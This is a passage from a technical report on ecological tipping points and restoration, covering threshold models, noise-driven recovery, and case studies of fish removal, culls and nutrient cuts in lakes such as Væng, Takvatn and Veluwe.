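How fast the manager lifts the cut doesn't matter for the cubic once it has settled in the good state, provided μ stays above −0.385. The good state always lies above 0.577 and the threshold always below it, so no sudden change of μ within this range can leave the system below the threshold. Systems with more variables can behave differently. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) studies a model of plants and the herbivores that eat them. The herbivores thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly but die out if it speeds up too fast, because tall, dense plants are harder to graze. For some driver paths, reversing the trend comes too late to prevent a collapse, and for others the reversal itself causes one. It is therefore safer to ease a driver cut in steps.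 When systems are linked, one tipping may also cause another to tip. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the law for linked systems that depends on the strength of the link and the difference in their speeds.

### The direction of a shock

The cubic model has one variable, which a shock can only raise or lower. A lake's state depends on its fish, plants, algae, zooplankton and mud, so a shock that changes only one of these may move the lake parallel to the threshold without ever crossing it.

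The earlier model of two competing species is enough to show this. Fassoni and Braga (2019), in *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations*, analyse a version without arrivals from outside, in which a native species n and an invader v can differ in strength and speed:

dn/dt = n(1 − n − αv)

dv/dt = δv(1 − v − βn)

The native population n and the invader population v are each expressed as a fraction of the maximum that species could reach alone. α is the strength of competition on the native, β is the strength of competition on the invader, and δ is the invader's growth rate relative to the native's. When α and β are both above 1, there are again two stable states, but only one species survives in each. When δ = 1, the threshold between them is the straight line v = n(β − 1)/(α − 1).

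If α = β = 2, whichever species is more abundant wins. Suppose the invader is at its maximum and natives survive at only 5 per cent of theirs. Culling 90 per cent of the invaders fails because they still outnumber the natives two to one, so the cull has to exceed 95 per cent. If no natives are left, no cull short of eradication works. Without a cull, the manager would have to stock natives to above their maximum. But if the manager culls just over half the invaders and stocks natives up to half their maximum, the natives win.

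A lasting change in the interaction also reduces the shock required. If α falls to 1.5, the threshold becomes v = 2n, so the cull needs to exceed only 90 per cent, or the manager can stock just over half a population of natives without any cull. Fassoni and Braga point out that a shock too small to work by itself can succeed after a parameter change moves the threshold closer. They also found that fast reproduction helps a species when both start out scarce, so a drastic clearance that leaves a few of each may favour the faster breeder, which is often the unwanted species.

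*Realistic Control of Network Dynamics* (Cornelius, Kath and Motter, 2013) gives the general rule that a shock can work only if the changes managers can make are able to move the system into the basin of attraction of the good state. The shock doesn't have to reach the good state itself. Managers can usually make only certain changes. For example, they may be able to reduce some populations but not increase them, and may have no access to others.

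Pushing the system straight towards the good state can therefore be the wrong choice. *Controlling Complex Networks with Compensatory Perturbations* (2011), an earlier version of the work, describes effective shocks that further reduce components already below their target levels. These shocks look harmful at first, but they move the system to a state from which its own dynamics carry it to the target.

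Nobody can map the basins of a large system to find such a shock, because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cornelius and colleagues instead start from the present state, simulate where it leads, and calculate which small permitted change to that state would bring the path closest to the target. They repeat this until the path reaches the target. In a 60-part model of the signals that keep leukaemia cells alive, they allowed one-time changes to 31 parts. The method found a successful shock for 67 per cent of 10,000 cancerous or pre-cancerous starting states. These shocks could usually be reduced to changes in a few parts, 3.4 on average.

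These calculations require an accurate model. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a shock designed with an imperfect model may send the system into the wrong basin. Ecologists know food webs far less precisely than the equations in such a simulation, so the method is better for suggesting combinations to test than for deciding how large a shock to apply.

### Removing the wrong thing from a lake

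Amemiya, Enomoto and colleagues (2005), in *Lake Restoration in Terms of Ecological Resilience*, asked which shock would clear a murky lake in a model of dissolved phosphorus, algae, zooplankton, the fish that eat zooplankton, and detritus (dead organic matter). At intermediate nutrient inflows, the model has both a clear and a murky state. Reducing the fish could not move it from murky to clear. The most effective way was to remove algae and detritus directly.

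The model's structure suggests why. Dead organisms become detritus, which decays and releases phosphorus for new algae. With fewer fish, zooplankton can eat more algae, but much of the phosphorus stays in the water or returns to it. Taking out algae and detritus also removes the phosphorus they contain.

Fish removal may still help in real lakes. The model has no underwater plants and no fish that dig in the mud, so it leaves out much of what the team at Lake Væng hoped to gain by removing bream. In a later overview in Japanese, *生物生態系の機能的階層構造と多重安定性*, Amemiya (2006) says the results best fit lakes with few plants and few bottom-feeding fish, such as some on the North American plains. He expects removing algae and detritus to help in other lakes as well.

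Amemiya also gives a figure for when a shock is worth trying. In shallow lakes, algal blooms set in at a phosphorus inflow of roughly 1 to 5 milligrams per square metre per day. If a lake receives so much phosphorus that only the murky state is stable, the inflow must first fall to about that range. In the same units, the expected inflow at Lake Væng after the diversion was about 4, down from 11, and the measured inflow at Lake Eymir was about 1.6. By this rule, reducing the phosphorus inflow had brought both lakes to the point where the effect of a shock could plausibly last.

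### Help from random variation

Weather, disease and good or bad breeding years constantly push a system about. Far from a tipping point these pushes hardly matter, but near one they can carry the system over the threshold. Ma, Korniss and colleagues (2020), in *Universality of noise-induced resilience restoration in spatially-extended ecological systems*, use a standard formula for the average wait:

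τ = 2π/√(V″(bad) |V″(threshold)|) × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

V is the height of the landscape, V″ is its curvature, ΔV is the increase in V from the bad state to the threshold, and σ is the strength of the random pushes. For the cubic, V = −μx − x²/2 + x⁴/4.

Let σ = 0.2, which at μ = 0 makes x wander by about 0.1 either side of the bad state. The average wait for an escape is about 1.2 million time units at μ = 0 but only about 350 at μ = 0.2. At μ = 0.3 the formula gives about 30, though it is less reliable when ΔV is so small. Between μ = 0 and 0.2, the smallest shock fell by only a third, while the average wait fell by a factor of more than 3,000, because the wait depends exponentially on ΔV. Raising μ also lengthens the average wait for a fall from the good state back to the bad one, to over 100 billion time units at μ = 0.2.

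So a manager who cannot bring the driver to its tipping point may still gain a great deal by getting close and then waiting for a favourable year. If a lake clears after a cut, it may be unclear whether the cut passed the tipping point or stopped short and was followed by good luck. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber showed that a temporary change can also shift a system subject to random pushes, even when the driver turns back before reaching the tipping point. The formula assumes frequent small pushes of constant strength, but real lakes also have rare, large ones such as storms and fish kills, so the waits it gives are best used for comparison.

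### One recovered patch

Large lakes and rangelands rarely change everywhere at once. Ma and colleagues simulated grids of linked patches, each randomly disturbed on its own, using four ecological models, including one of nutrients in a lake and one of underwater plants in murky water. They started every patch in the bad state and chose conditions under which the good state had a much larger basin. A single recovered patch was enough to start a wider recovery, because it helped push its neighbours across the threshold.

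In a grid of 100 patches, a single cluster usually formed and took over. The wait for it depended on chance and varied widely between runs. In a grid of 10,000 patches, with pushes of the same strength, several clusters formed in different places and the recovery time was similar in every run. When the pushes were weak, larger systems recovered sooner on average because they had more patches where a recovery could start.

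In less favourable conditions, the surrounding bad area spreads into a recovered patch until the patch is gone. If each place follows the cubic and mixes with its neighbours at a rate D, a standard result is that a straight boundary between the good and bad areas moves into the bad area at a speed of −3x̂√(D/2), where x̂ is the threshold value of x. The good area therefore expands when μ is above 0, because the threshold is then negative, and shrinks when μ is below 0, because the threshold is then positive. At μ = 0 the boundary does not move.

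A small round patch is also less able to grow because bad conditions surround it on all sides. It grows only if its radius is more than about D divided by the boundary speed. This minimum radius is 4.7√D at μ = 0.1 and 2.3√D at μ = 0.2, where √D is roughly the distance over which conditions mix in one time unit. These figures are approximate for patches this small.

In the cubic, the driver level μ = 0, well short of the tipping point, therefore determines how much of the area needs treatment. Below it, a manager has to shock the entire system or fence off the treated part, because any treated patch left open will eventually disappear. Above it, one large enough patch can convert the rest. A restored bay that turns murky again might have stayed clear if the inflow had also been cut moderately.

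### What a manager can rarely measure

All these calculations start from a known equation. In a real lake, the manager can measure the present condition and usually the driver, but it is much harder to determine the position of the threshold, the tipping point for recovery, and the shape of the basin in the other variables. Observers locate the tipping point mainly by passing it, as at Lake Veluwe, and even then a lag can leave its position uncertain.

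The speed of response is easier to estimate. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber use the correlation between successive measurements. If that correlation is a and the measurements are Δt apart, the system recovers from small disturbances at a rate of about (1 − a)/Δt. The d in their law is this rate squared, divided by the distance to the tipping point, so calculating it still requires that unknown distance. The estimate is also biased if the driver is still far from the tipping point. In the cubic, using the recovery rate at μ = 0 gives 10.1 time units as the time a gradual cut peaking at 0.4 must spend past the tipping point, but the correct figure is 12.4.

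Errors in the estimated tipping point matter most for cuts that only just pass it. If a manager plans to raise μ to 0.4 and the true tipping point is 0.02 (about 5 per cent) lower than estimated, the passage time is 13 units instead of 19, but if it is 0.02 higher, the system never recovers. With a deeper cut, raising μ to 0.6, the same error leaves the passage time between 4.9 and 5.4 units. When the tipping point is uncertain, a deeper cut therefore both speeds recovery and reduces the risk that the system never recovers. Field records of how deep and how long real cuts had to be, covered later in this report, are a better guide to the size needed than any formula.

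It may be possible to find the threshold by pushing similar enclosures or small plots by different amounts and recording how fast each returns. Operators of AI agents have an advantage here, since they can often copy the whole group and push each copy differently. In the cubic, the initial speed of return rises with the size of the push up to x = −0.577, then falls to zero at the threshold. So if plots given a larger push initially return more slowly than those given a smaller one, the threshold is probably not much further away.

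## One large intervention: fish removal, culls and shrub clearance

The calculations so far treat a shock as a single push of known size. In practice, a shock takes months or years of work with nets, traps or poison, and the survivors breed in the meantime. In lakes, which have the longest records of such shocks, removing enough fish usually clears the water for a few years. Lasting change is rarer, and it seems to depend less on the weight of fish removed than on whether something keeps the number of young fish low afterwards.

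### How managers remove fish

Biomanipulation means changing a lake's food web to clear the water, usually by removing fish that eat zooplankton or dig in the mud. These include roach and bream in Europe and sunfish and gizzard shad in North America. *What is the influence of a reduction of planktivorous and benthivorous fish* (Bernes, Carpenter and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 128 treatments in 123 lakes. Of these treatments, 102 included fish removal. Managers used only fishing in 81 cases, applied rotenone or another fish poison in 11, and partly or completely drained the lake in 10. In 35 of the 102, they also released predatory fish such as pike or perch. In the other 26 treatments, they only released predators.

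Removing fish weakens the murky loop at the two links described earlier, and it can also help young predators. Young perch eat the same small animals as roach, so where roach are crowded, few perch grow large enough to eat fish. Murky water also harms predators that hunt by sight more than it harms roach and bream. Thinning the roach may therefore produce more large perch, which then eat young roach.

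### How much fish, and how long the effect lasts

Managers removed between 41 and 1,360 kilograms of fish per hectare from 36 mainly shallow, nutrient-rich Danish lakes. Removing less than 200 kilograms per hectare within three years had only minor effects. Where they removed more, chlorophyll, phosphorus, nitrogen and suspended particles fell to 50 to 70 per cent of their earlier levels, and underwater plants increased in most of the lakes. Most of these improvements lasted 6 to 10 years, then many lakes gradually moved back towards their old condition.

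Suspended particles and water clarity improved most and for longest, while chlorophyll improved least, probably because bream, which stir up the mud, stayed scarce, but roach returned to their former biomass and ate the zooplankton again. A single removal can therefore have a lasting effect on one of the feedbacks that keep the water murky and only a brief effect on another.

Søndergaard, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), in *Lake restoration*, found a similar pattern in more than 70 Danish and Dutch restoration projects, most of which involved fish removal. In more than half of the fish removals, the water became clearer and chlorophyll fell by over half within the first few years. The effects were strongest four to six years after the fishing began. Most of the few lakes with longer records were turbid again within ten years. The most likely causes were too small a cut in the nutrient inflow,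 phosphorus released from the mud, and a lack of underwater plants.

Bernes and colleagues combined results from all the lakes with usable data. On average, a Secchi disc was visible 0.22 metres deeper during the treatment than before it, and 0.46 metres deeper in the three years afterwards. Chlorophyll was 22 micrograms per litre lower during the treatment and 30 lower in those three years. Releasing predators without removing other fish had no significant effect on either measure.

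Lakes fished more heavily per hectare per year improved more while the treatment lasted. Chlorophyll also fell further in small lakes and in lakes rich in phosphorus. Phosphorus-rich lakes start with more algae to lose, so their larger drop is compatible with the Danish evidence that phosphorus causes relapse. A large initial response therefore doesn't reliably indicate a lasting improvement.

These studies are not independent evidence. Of the 128 treatments in the review, 68 were in Denmark or the Netherlands, where the treated lakes had a median area of 23 hectares and a median depth of 1.5 metres. The averages may not apply to larger or deeper lakes.

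### Why the true average is probably smaller

From the fourth year after treatment, the average improvement was no longer statistically significant, or only barely so. This does not prove that the improvement had disappeared, because the average showed no obvious decline even after seven years and became more uncertain as fewer lakes still had data.

The steady average doesn't prove lasting success either, because of a selection effect. Bernes and colleagues followed each lake only until its next large intervention. Managers often removed fish again because the water had deteriorated, and those lakes then dropped out of the data. Suppose ten lakes each gain half a metre of clarity, and after five years five of them have lost it all and are treated again. The five lakes left in the data still show an average gain of half a metre, but the average for all ten would have been a quarter of a metre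 without the second treatment. Six of the 13 treatments with long, nearly unbroken records also had follow-up measures such as stocking or aeration, which may have prolonged the benefit.

The review also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish good results more often than bad ones. The team plotted each study's result against its precision. If every study were published, the imprecise results would scatter evenly around the precise ones. Instead, the precise studies generally reported effects closer to zero, which suggests that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The pattern could also arise because small lakes respond more strongly and have fewer measurements, which makes their results less precise.

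Another weakness is that nearly all of these studies compare a lake with its own past, and only three of the 128 treatments relied on a comparison with similar untreated lakes. Managers tend to act after a run of bad summers, which may be followed by better ones whatever they do. Together, these problems make 0.46 metres more likely to be too high than too low as a forecast for the next lake. The effect is still hard to dismiss, because heavier fishing brought larger improvements and some lakes responded the same way twice.

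### Treating the same lake again

Lake Væng is the best example of a repeated response. The removal that began there in 1986 took out about 250 kilograms of fish per hectare, roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the roach and bream by weight. Roach made up 98 per cent of the fish caught but only 38 per cent of the weight, because the average roach weighed about 8 grams and the average bream more than a kilogram.

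Visibility rose from 0.6 metres to between 1.3 and 1.6 metres and stayed there until 1996. Underwater plants spread from less than 0.1 per cent of the lake to about 80 per cent within three years. They collapsed in 1992 and 1993, returned, and then disappeared again from 1997. For the next ten years the lake was as murky as before.

Between October 2007 and May 2009, a second removal took out 2.8 tonnes of fish, or 175 kilograms per hectare. The water cleared just as quickly, and plants covered 64 to 75 per cent of the lake from 2010 to 2015, when the published record ends. Søndergaard and colleagues suggest that the lake needed less fishing this time because it already held many small perch, which could grow large enough to eat fish once roach were scarce. The average perch weighed 5 to 16 grams in the murky years and 27 to 82 grams in the clear years that followed. However, the team could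 not tell whether the lake held fewer fish before the second removal than before the first, which would also explain why less fishing was enough.

As the effect of the first treatment faded, the most visible change was the return of the fish. In the first years after the removal, a standard test net caught less than 1.5 kilograms a night. From 1991 the catch rose quickly to between 3 and 6 kilograms, and over the next decade the number of fish per net grew from under 100 to several hundred. Søndergaard and colleagues doubt that wintering birds caused the decline, although the birds ate a lot of the plants and there were up to 800 coots and 300 swans on the lake in the winter of 1991–92. A lake whose only stable state is murky would relapse at about the same pace, because its predatory fish take a decade or more to respond.

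Phosphorus helps to explain why the lake could not withstand the returning fish. Groundwater brings in an estimated 1.3 to 1.8 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, about twice the 0.6 to 0.8 suggested as the maximum for a lasting effect in shallow lakes. Amemiya's rougher range, given earlier, put Væng among the lakes where the effect of a shock could plausibly last, so the relapse favours the stricter limit. But the inflow has not changed noticeably since 1981, so it cannot explain why the lake relapsed when it did.

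Phosphorus stored in the mud during clear years may make each relapse more likely. In those years, phosphorus in the water fell by about half with no change in the inflow, because the mud retained more of it. This phosphorus builds up near the surface of the mud. If the lake turned murky again, it could return to the water and help sustain the murky state. Søndergaard and colleagues expect the lake to need regular fish removals at its present nutrient levels.

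Lake Christina, a shallow lake in Minnesota, has had three deliberate fish kills, each followed by 5 to 10 years of clear water. *A 200-year perspective on alternative stable state theory and lake management* (Hobbs, Hobbs and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the lake's earlier history from algal remains and other traces in the mud. It reports only one lasting shift, from clear to murky, in the early 1950s. Farming or growing numbers of waterfowl had already enriched the lake with nutrients, and a dam built in 1936 had roughly doubled its depth. The deeper lake supported more of the fish that eat zooplankton and dig in the mud.

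None of the fish kills changed the dam or the nutrients. In the two-century sediment record, the clear periods look like temporary interruptions of one persistent murky state. A manager looking only at recent decades would see the lake switch back and forth, and might conclude that both conditions were stable. A fourth fish kill would probably also clear the water only temporarily, so its budget would need to allow for a fifth.

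### A cull that lasted three decades

Lake Takvatn in northern Norway covers about 15 square kilometres and is up to 80 metres deep. Brown trout were once its only fish, but heavy fishing depleted them, and in 1930 local people released about 40 Arctic char to replace them. By 1980 the lake held a dense population of small, old, heavily parasitised char and very few trout.

Stocking predators had already failed. *Takvatnprosjektet* (Amundsen, Smalås and colleagues, 2015) describes the release of several thousand young trout a year between 1975 and 1980, from a strain known to feed on small char. These trout eat fish only once they are longer than 25 centimetres. Until then they had to compete with char and sticklebacks for food, and the few caught later had hardly grown. The same difficulty may explain some of the poor results of stocking alone in the review by Bernes and colleagues.

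Local landowners and researchers from the University of Tromsø then tried removing the prey instead. They tested small-meshed nets, seines and a home-made trawl before settling on traps baited with cod roe, which were cheap and let them release large fish unharmed. Volunteers divided the lake into five zones with 30 traps each. Between 1984 and 1989 they removed 666,000 char weighing 31.3 tonnes.

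The average char in the traps weighed 61 grams in 1984 and 67 grams in 1985, but only 35 grams in 1986, the third year. The traps had removed many of the old adults that had been eating most of the food, so far more young char survived. If the volunteers had stopped then, the young fish could soon have filled the lake again. They continued for three more full seasons, with smaller catches in 1990 and 1991, and thinned out the young fish too. By the end, char density near the shore was about a fifth of its original level.

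Trout began to increase in 1990 and eventually became about 30 times as numerous, the ecologist Lennart Persson told Scientific American. In *Density-dependent interactions in an Arctic char*, Persson, Amundsen and colleagues explain how a cull of prey could help a predator. They assume that a trout can eat char between 7 and 40 per cent of its own length and does best at 20 per cent. A 30-centimetre trout therefore needs char of about 2 to 12 centimetres. Crowded, underfed adult char produce few young, so the lake had many char but few that trout could eat. Once the adults were scarce, the survivors grew and bred better. The trout then ate enough young char to prevent crowding, so the remaining char kept growing and producing more young for the trout to eat.

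Persson and colleagues tested this explanation against data from 1980 to 2006, when char density varied about tenfold and trout density about twentyfold. Char grew more slowly when they were numerous, but their growth did not depend on the number of trout. Large trout were in better condition in years with more small char, although this result depended on two years when small char were very scarce. The team found no sign that competition from char harmed trout 10 centimetres or longer. The test did not include smaller trout, so it does not contradict the account of why stocking failed.

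The change has lasted well beyond one generation. *Culling prey promotes predator recovery* (2007) reported that it had lasted more than 15 years and described it as experimental evidence of an alternative stable state. Indrebø (2023), in *Long-Term Effects on Somatic Growth, Life History Traits and Population Biology*, found that the char population still had its new mix of ages and sizes more than three decades after the cull. Char density rose for a few years after the cull, then fell and settled at 20 to 30 per cent of its original level. Trout showed no similar recovery in a nearby lake without a cull.

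The improvement at Takvatn might not have lasted without limits on gill nets after the cull. Managers first banned the nets, and later allowed them only in July with a mesh of at most 22 millimetres, which protects the large fish that eat small char. Amundsen and colleagues warn that overfishing those large fish could return the lake to its earlier state, with much less effort than the cull took.

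The effects of a heavier cull elsewhere in northern Norway did not last. *Long-term ecological studies in northern lakes* (Amundsen, Primicerio and colleagues, 2018) describes the removal of 153 tonnes of whitefish from Stuorajavri, a lake of 25 square kilometres, in 1981–1983 and again in 2002–2004. Whitefish density fell about as much as char density had at Takvatn, and the survivors grew faster and carried fewer parasites, but the fish community returned to its earlier condition. The culls at both lakes left many fish alive to breed, but a predator came to control their young only at Takvatn. The Takvatn cull also ran for six consecutive years, while each campaign at Stuorajavri lasted three. Two lakes are too few to show which difference mattered more.

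### Invasive carp, crayfish and trout

Removing an invasive species can also have a lasting effect even if it is not eradicated. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* (Vander Zanden, Gorsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Lake Wingra, a shallow, 140-hectare urban lake in Wisconsin where common carp kept the water murky. In 2005, researchers closed off one hectare to carp, and by the following year the water there was clearer than in the rest of the lake and native plants were responding. In March 2008, a commercial fisher netted 23,600 kilograms of carp through the ice. The lake became clear, plants spread into deeper water, and the improvement has lasted about 15 years.

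Lake Wingra still receives nutrient-rich stormwater, but this did not undo the carp removal within ten years, so a continuing inflow does not always reverse a fish removal that quickly. One hypothesis is that bluegill, a native sunfish, eat enough carp eggs and young to keep the carp from recovering. The enclosure gave the managers good evidence that carp were the right target before they paid for the full removal. It could not show whether the rest of the lake would stay clear with some carp left in it.

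At 64-hectare Sparkling Lake, researchers trapped invasive rusty crayfish for eight years from 2001, while managers limited the catch of game fish that eat crayfish. Trap catches fell by more than 95 per cent, and native crayfish and sunfish gradually recovered. Rusty crayfish have stayed scarce in the nearly 15 years since trapping ended. Statistical models of the record could not distinguish a move between two stable states from a sharp response to a change in conditions. As at Takvatn, the removal was combined with protection of predators, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

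Removing some of the trout from Przedni Staw Polski, a 7.7-hectare mountain lake in Poland, made the water clearer. The lake had no fish until people introduced trout in the mid-twentieth century. Ślusarczyk, Brzeziński and colleagues (2026) report in *Effects of fish stocking and removal on plankton communities and trophic status* that crews removed 5,453 trout with nets and rods between 2021 and 2023. Visibility rose from 7 to 17 metres, while the water became less clear in a neighbouring lake where trout remained abundant.

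The team had expected large zooplankton to return and eat the algae, but they did not. The likelier cause is a fall in phosphorus. Trout in these lakes feed heavily on insects that fall onto the surface, and they release phosphorus from that food into the water. The team uses an estimate of 1,100 milligrams per fish for each ice-free season. At that rate, the removed trout had been adding about 78 milligrams per square metre a year, more than half of the 125 milligrams the team takes as the limit for a nutrient-poor lake.

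This source of phosphorus will grow again if the trout population recovers. Ślusarczyk and colleagues conclude that the lake's natural food web can recover only if the trout are completely eradicated. Clear water alone is incomplete evidence of recovery, because the grazing zooplankton that would help keep it clear may still be missing, as they are here.

### Clearing shrubs and weeds

On rangelands, clearing or burning shrubs is the counterpart of removing fish. It is meant to free enough water, light and space for grass to persist. In the New Mexico grazing experiment described earlier, clearing 4.5 hectares of shrubs did not speed up the recovery of the grass, though old shrubland with little grass left to spread might respond differently.

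Regrowth is the other difficulty. When fire or cutting kills only the top of a mesquite, the plant resprouts from buds at its base, so the cleared ground can fill with many-stemmed shrubs. Some other species, such as the Ashe juniper of central Texas, do not resprout, and a fire that kills the crown kills the tree. The same fire can therefore have a lasting effect on juniper but only a brief one on mesquite. Even where fire kills the adult plants, new ones can grow from seeds in the soil.

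Repeated treatment of water weeds can harm other life in a lake. At Lake Ellwood in Wisconsin, managers applied a herbicide every year for ten years against an invasive hybrid of Eurasian watermilfoil. They had hoped that small, local treatments would be enough after the first one, but the plant grew back too quickly. Vander Zanden and colleagues link the treatments to a decline in zooplankton and to years in which largemouth bass and bluegill produced few surviving young. Both recovered after the treatments stopped. A comparison of many Wisconsin lakes found that lake-wide herbicide treatment harmed aquatic plants more than the milfoil did.

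### Recognising a failing shock

The weight removed per hectare, which managers often use to plan a removal, says little about whether the result will last.

| Lake | Main target | Removed, kg per hectare | Period of work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Væng, first removal | roach and bream | 250 | 1986–1988 | clear until 1996 |
| Væng, second removal | roach and bream | 175 | 2007–2009 | still clear in 2015 |
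| Wingra | carp | 169 | March 2008 | clear for about 15 years |
| Przedni Staw Polski | trout | 85 | 2021–2023 | much clearer, large zooplankton still missing |
| Stuorajavri | whitefish | 61 | 1981–1983 and 2002–2004 | returned to its earlier condition |
| Takvatn | Arctic char | 21 | 1984–1989 | changed for over 30 years |

Three of the removals that made the water clearer fell below the Danish guideline of 200 kilograms per hectare, and the smallest removal of all, at Takvatn, had the longest-lasting effect. An unproductive lake like Takvatn holds far fewer fish per hectare than a nutrient-rich Danish one, so a smaller catch can be a larger share of the stock. The share of the stock removed is a better measure than kilograms per hectare of whether a removal is too small.

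Ślusarczyk and colleagues estimate the size of the fish stock from the fall in catches. If crews remove Y fish and the catch per net falls by a factor of E, the lake held about Y × E/(E − 1) fish at the start. If they remove 5,000 fish, a threefold fall in the catch implies that 2,500 remain, while a tenfold fall implies about 560. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of net, because brown trout catches in the Polish lake fell threefold near the shore and tenfold in open water. The method also assumes that few new fish join the stock during the work and that the survivors are as easy to catch as before.

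A removal that is too slow can look successful if judged only by the number of fish caught. At Takvatn the traps caught 104,000 char in 1985 and 100,000 in 1989, although standard test nets showed that the population had shrunk greatly. Steady catches can also mean that young fish are replacing those removed. To distinguish the two, a manager needs test nets set in the same way every year and the average weight of the fish caught. If the weight drops while the number in the test nets stays level or rises, the crew is removing fish no faster than they are replaced, and has to fish harder or stop and save the money.

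If a removal has the **wrong target**, it can go to plan but hardly change the condition it was meant to improve, as with the New Mexico shrubs. A test in a fenced plot or a closed-off bay can reveal this cheaply, as the carp enclosure did at Lake Wingra. Lake Christina is a less obvious case, because removing fish cleared the water each time, but only for a few years. A permanent change would have had to deal with the lake's depth or its nutrients.

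**Lack of follow-up** is the easiest failure to miss, since the water may look clearest when the relapse begins. In 1991 Lake Væng had the lowest chlorophyll of its first clear period, 9.4 micrograms per litre, but fish catches in the test nets began to rise that year, six years before the plants disappeared. A manager who monitored the fish as well as the water would have had several years to try a small second removal.

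## Removing the driver: nutrient cuts, fishing closures and destocking

The effects of fish removals often faded in lakes where the nutrient inflow stayed high. Cutting the inflow, or the fishing or grazing that caused the decline in other ecosystems, avoids this problem, but the results can take decades to appear. Whether managers should keep these restrictions in place during the wait depends on how much they have actually reduced the driver and on what is delaying recovery. A self-reinforcing feedback may be maintaining the bad state, a store left over from earlier inputs may still be running down, or a second pressure may have replaced the first.

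### Seventeen years at Lake Veluwe

Land reclamation created Lake Veluwe in the central Netherlands in 1957. The lake covers 3,050 hectares and averages 1.5 metres deep. At first the bottom was visible throughout, and stoneworts (large, plant-like algae) grew in extensive meadows. Sewage and farm streams then added nutrients to the water. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone and a cyanobacterium, Planktothrix, bloomed all year. In 1979 the Dutch authorities cut the phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. They also began flushing the lake each winter with low-phosphorus water from a neighbouring polder.

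Phosphorus and chlorophyll in the water soon fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water did not clear. Planktothrix dominated until about 1985, the first stoneworts returned around 1990, and the whole lake became clear only in 1996.

The phosphorus levels usually quoted for Veluwe are 0.20 milligrams per litre for the loss of the plants and 0.10 for their return. The return below 0.10 rests on direct measurements, but the evidence for the loss is weaker. Phosphorus measurements began in 1969, when the summer average was already above 0.20 and a considerable area of stoneworts remained. For earlier years, Ibelings and colleagues estimated phosphorus from chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, and plant cover from monthly counts of swans, coots and other birds that eat stoneworts. They used the bird counts because in later years the weight of these birds had tracked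 the amount of stoneworts almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). These estimates put cover at 60 per cent of the lake in the early 1960s and 10 per cent in 1967, when phosphorus was about 0.17. So the plants had thinned badly before phosphorus reached 0.20, and the true gap between the two levels may be somewhat narrower than usually quoted.

To find out why the water stayed murky, the team divided the loss of light into parts:

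1/S = 0.16 + 0.011C + R

S is the Secchi depth in metres and C is chlorophyll in micrograms per litre. The 0.16 accounts for the water itself, and R for everything else, mainly suspended mud. After 1979, C fell to around 50 but R stayed above 2, so the Secchi depth was at most 37 centimetres. With the same algae and no suspended mud, the disc would have been visible to 1.4 metres.

Veluwe therefore had a legacy store, mostly of loose material that had built up on the bottom during the murky years and that wind and bream kept stirring into the water. Phosphorus release from the mud mattered little, partly because water passes through the lake quickly. The store and the feedback that kept the lake murky together delayed recovery.

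The nutrient cut did not end the delay by itself. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishers took about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare a year, and the stock fell from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The stoneworts then spread from the shallows into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter out algae, returned in large numbers. A run of cold winters in the mid-1980s had probably helped end the dominance of Planktothrix. Nitrogen also fell. In 1996 and 1997, when stonewort cover rose from under 30 to over 60 per cent, nitrogen was below a level that may have held the plants back. Ibelings and colleagues cannot be sure that the lake would have recovered fully without the bream fishing. The lake's 17 years are therefore a poor estimate of how long a nutrient cut alone would take.

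For several years before the bream stock fell, the water was clear above the stonewort beds and murky in the deeper parts of the lake. After a storm, the water over the beds soon cleared again. This is good evidence that clear and murky water could both persist at the same phosphorus level, because both were present in one lake at the same time.

### Thirty-five lakes after a nutrient cut

*Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2005) compared 35 lakes in Europe and North America, 22 of them shallow, over 5 to 35 years after their phosphorus inflow fell. Managers had also removed many fish from three of the lakes, including Veluwe, but in most the nutrient cut was the only measure.

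The team needed to know how much phosphorus each lake should contain once it had adjusted to its new inflow. They used a standard equation:

P(lake) = P(inflow) / (1 + √t)

where t is the average time, in years, that water stays in the lake. Water stays in Veluwe for 0.14 years, so its concentration should settle at about 73 per cent of that in the inflow. In Lake Geneva, where water stays for 12 years and more of the phosphorus settles out, the figure is 22 per cent. If a lake contains much more than the equation predicts, the extra phosphorus is probably coming from the mud.

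Most lakes contained more phosphorus than predicted for the first five to ten years, but were close to the expected level after 10 to 15 years. The time needed to replace old water can't explain this delay in rapidly flushed lakes, because about 95 per cent of the old water leaves within three residence times, or five months at Veluwe. Residence time made little difference to the length of the delay, probably because rapidly flushed lakes had often received more pollution and so had more phosphorus in their mud.

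Nitrogen usually responded in less than five years, because bacteria turn the surplus into gas and little of it builds up in the mud. Fish populations also changed faster than many lake ecologists had expected. Catches fell in 82 per cent of the lakes with data, and predators made up a larger share of the fish in 80 per cent. Most of the major changes came within ten years, without anyone removing fish to cause them.

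Underwater plants responded less predictably. They became more abundant in eight lakes, did not change in four and declined in three. Clearer water may not be enough for plants to return if few seeds remain or birds eat the new shoots. Respondents to the study's questionnaire also reported whether plants had followed a different path during recovery than during enrichment, as hysteresis would imply. They answered yes for four lakes and no for another four, including, oddly, Veluwe. The question could refer to changes in plant species as well as plant cover, so the answer does not overturn the longer record from Veluwe, but it shows that even people who know a lake well may disagree about its history.

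Many of these lakes never reached the phosphorus level at which Veluwe's plants came back. In the last year studied, 12 of the 22 shallow lakes still had more than 0.10 milligrams of phosphorus per litre in summer. Phosphorus in Gundsømagle, Denmark, had more than halved, from 1.18 to 0.51 milligrams per litre, but was still extremely high. In Lake Balaton in Hungary and Lake Okeechobee in Florida, phosphorus had risen despite the cuts. A lake may stay murky in these conditions because its managers have not cut the inflow far enough, rather than because it is stuck in a bad stable state.

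### Phosphorus in the mud

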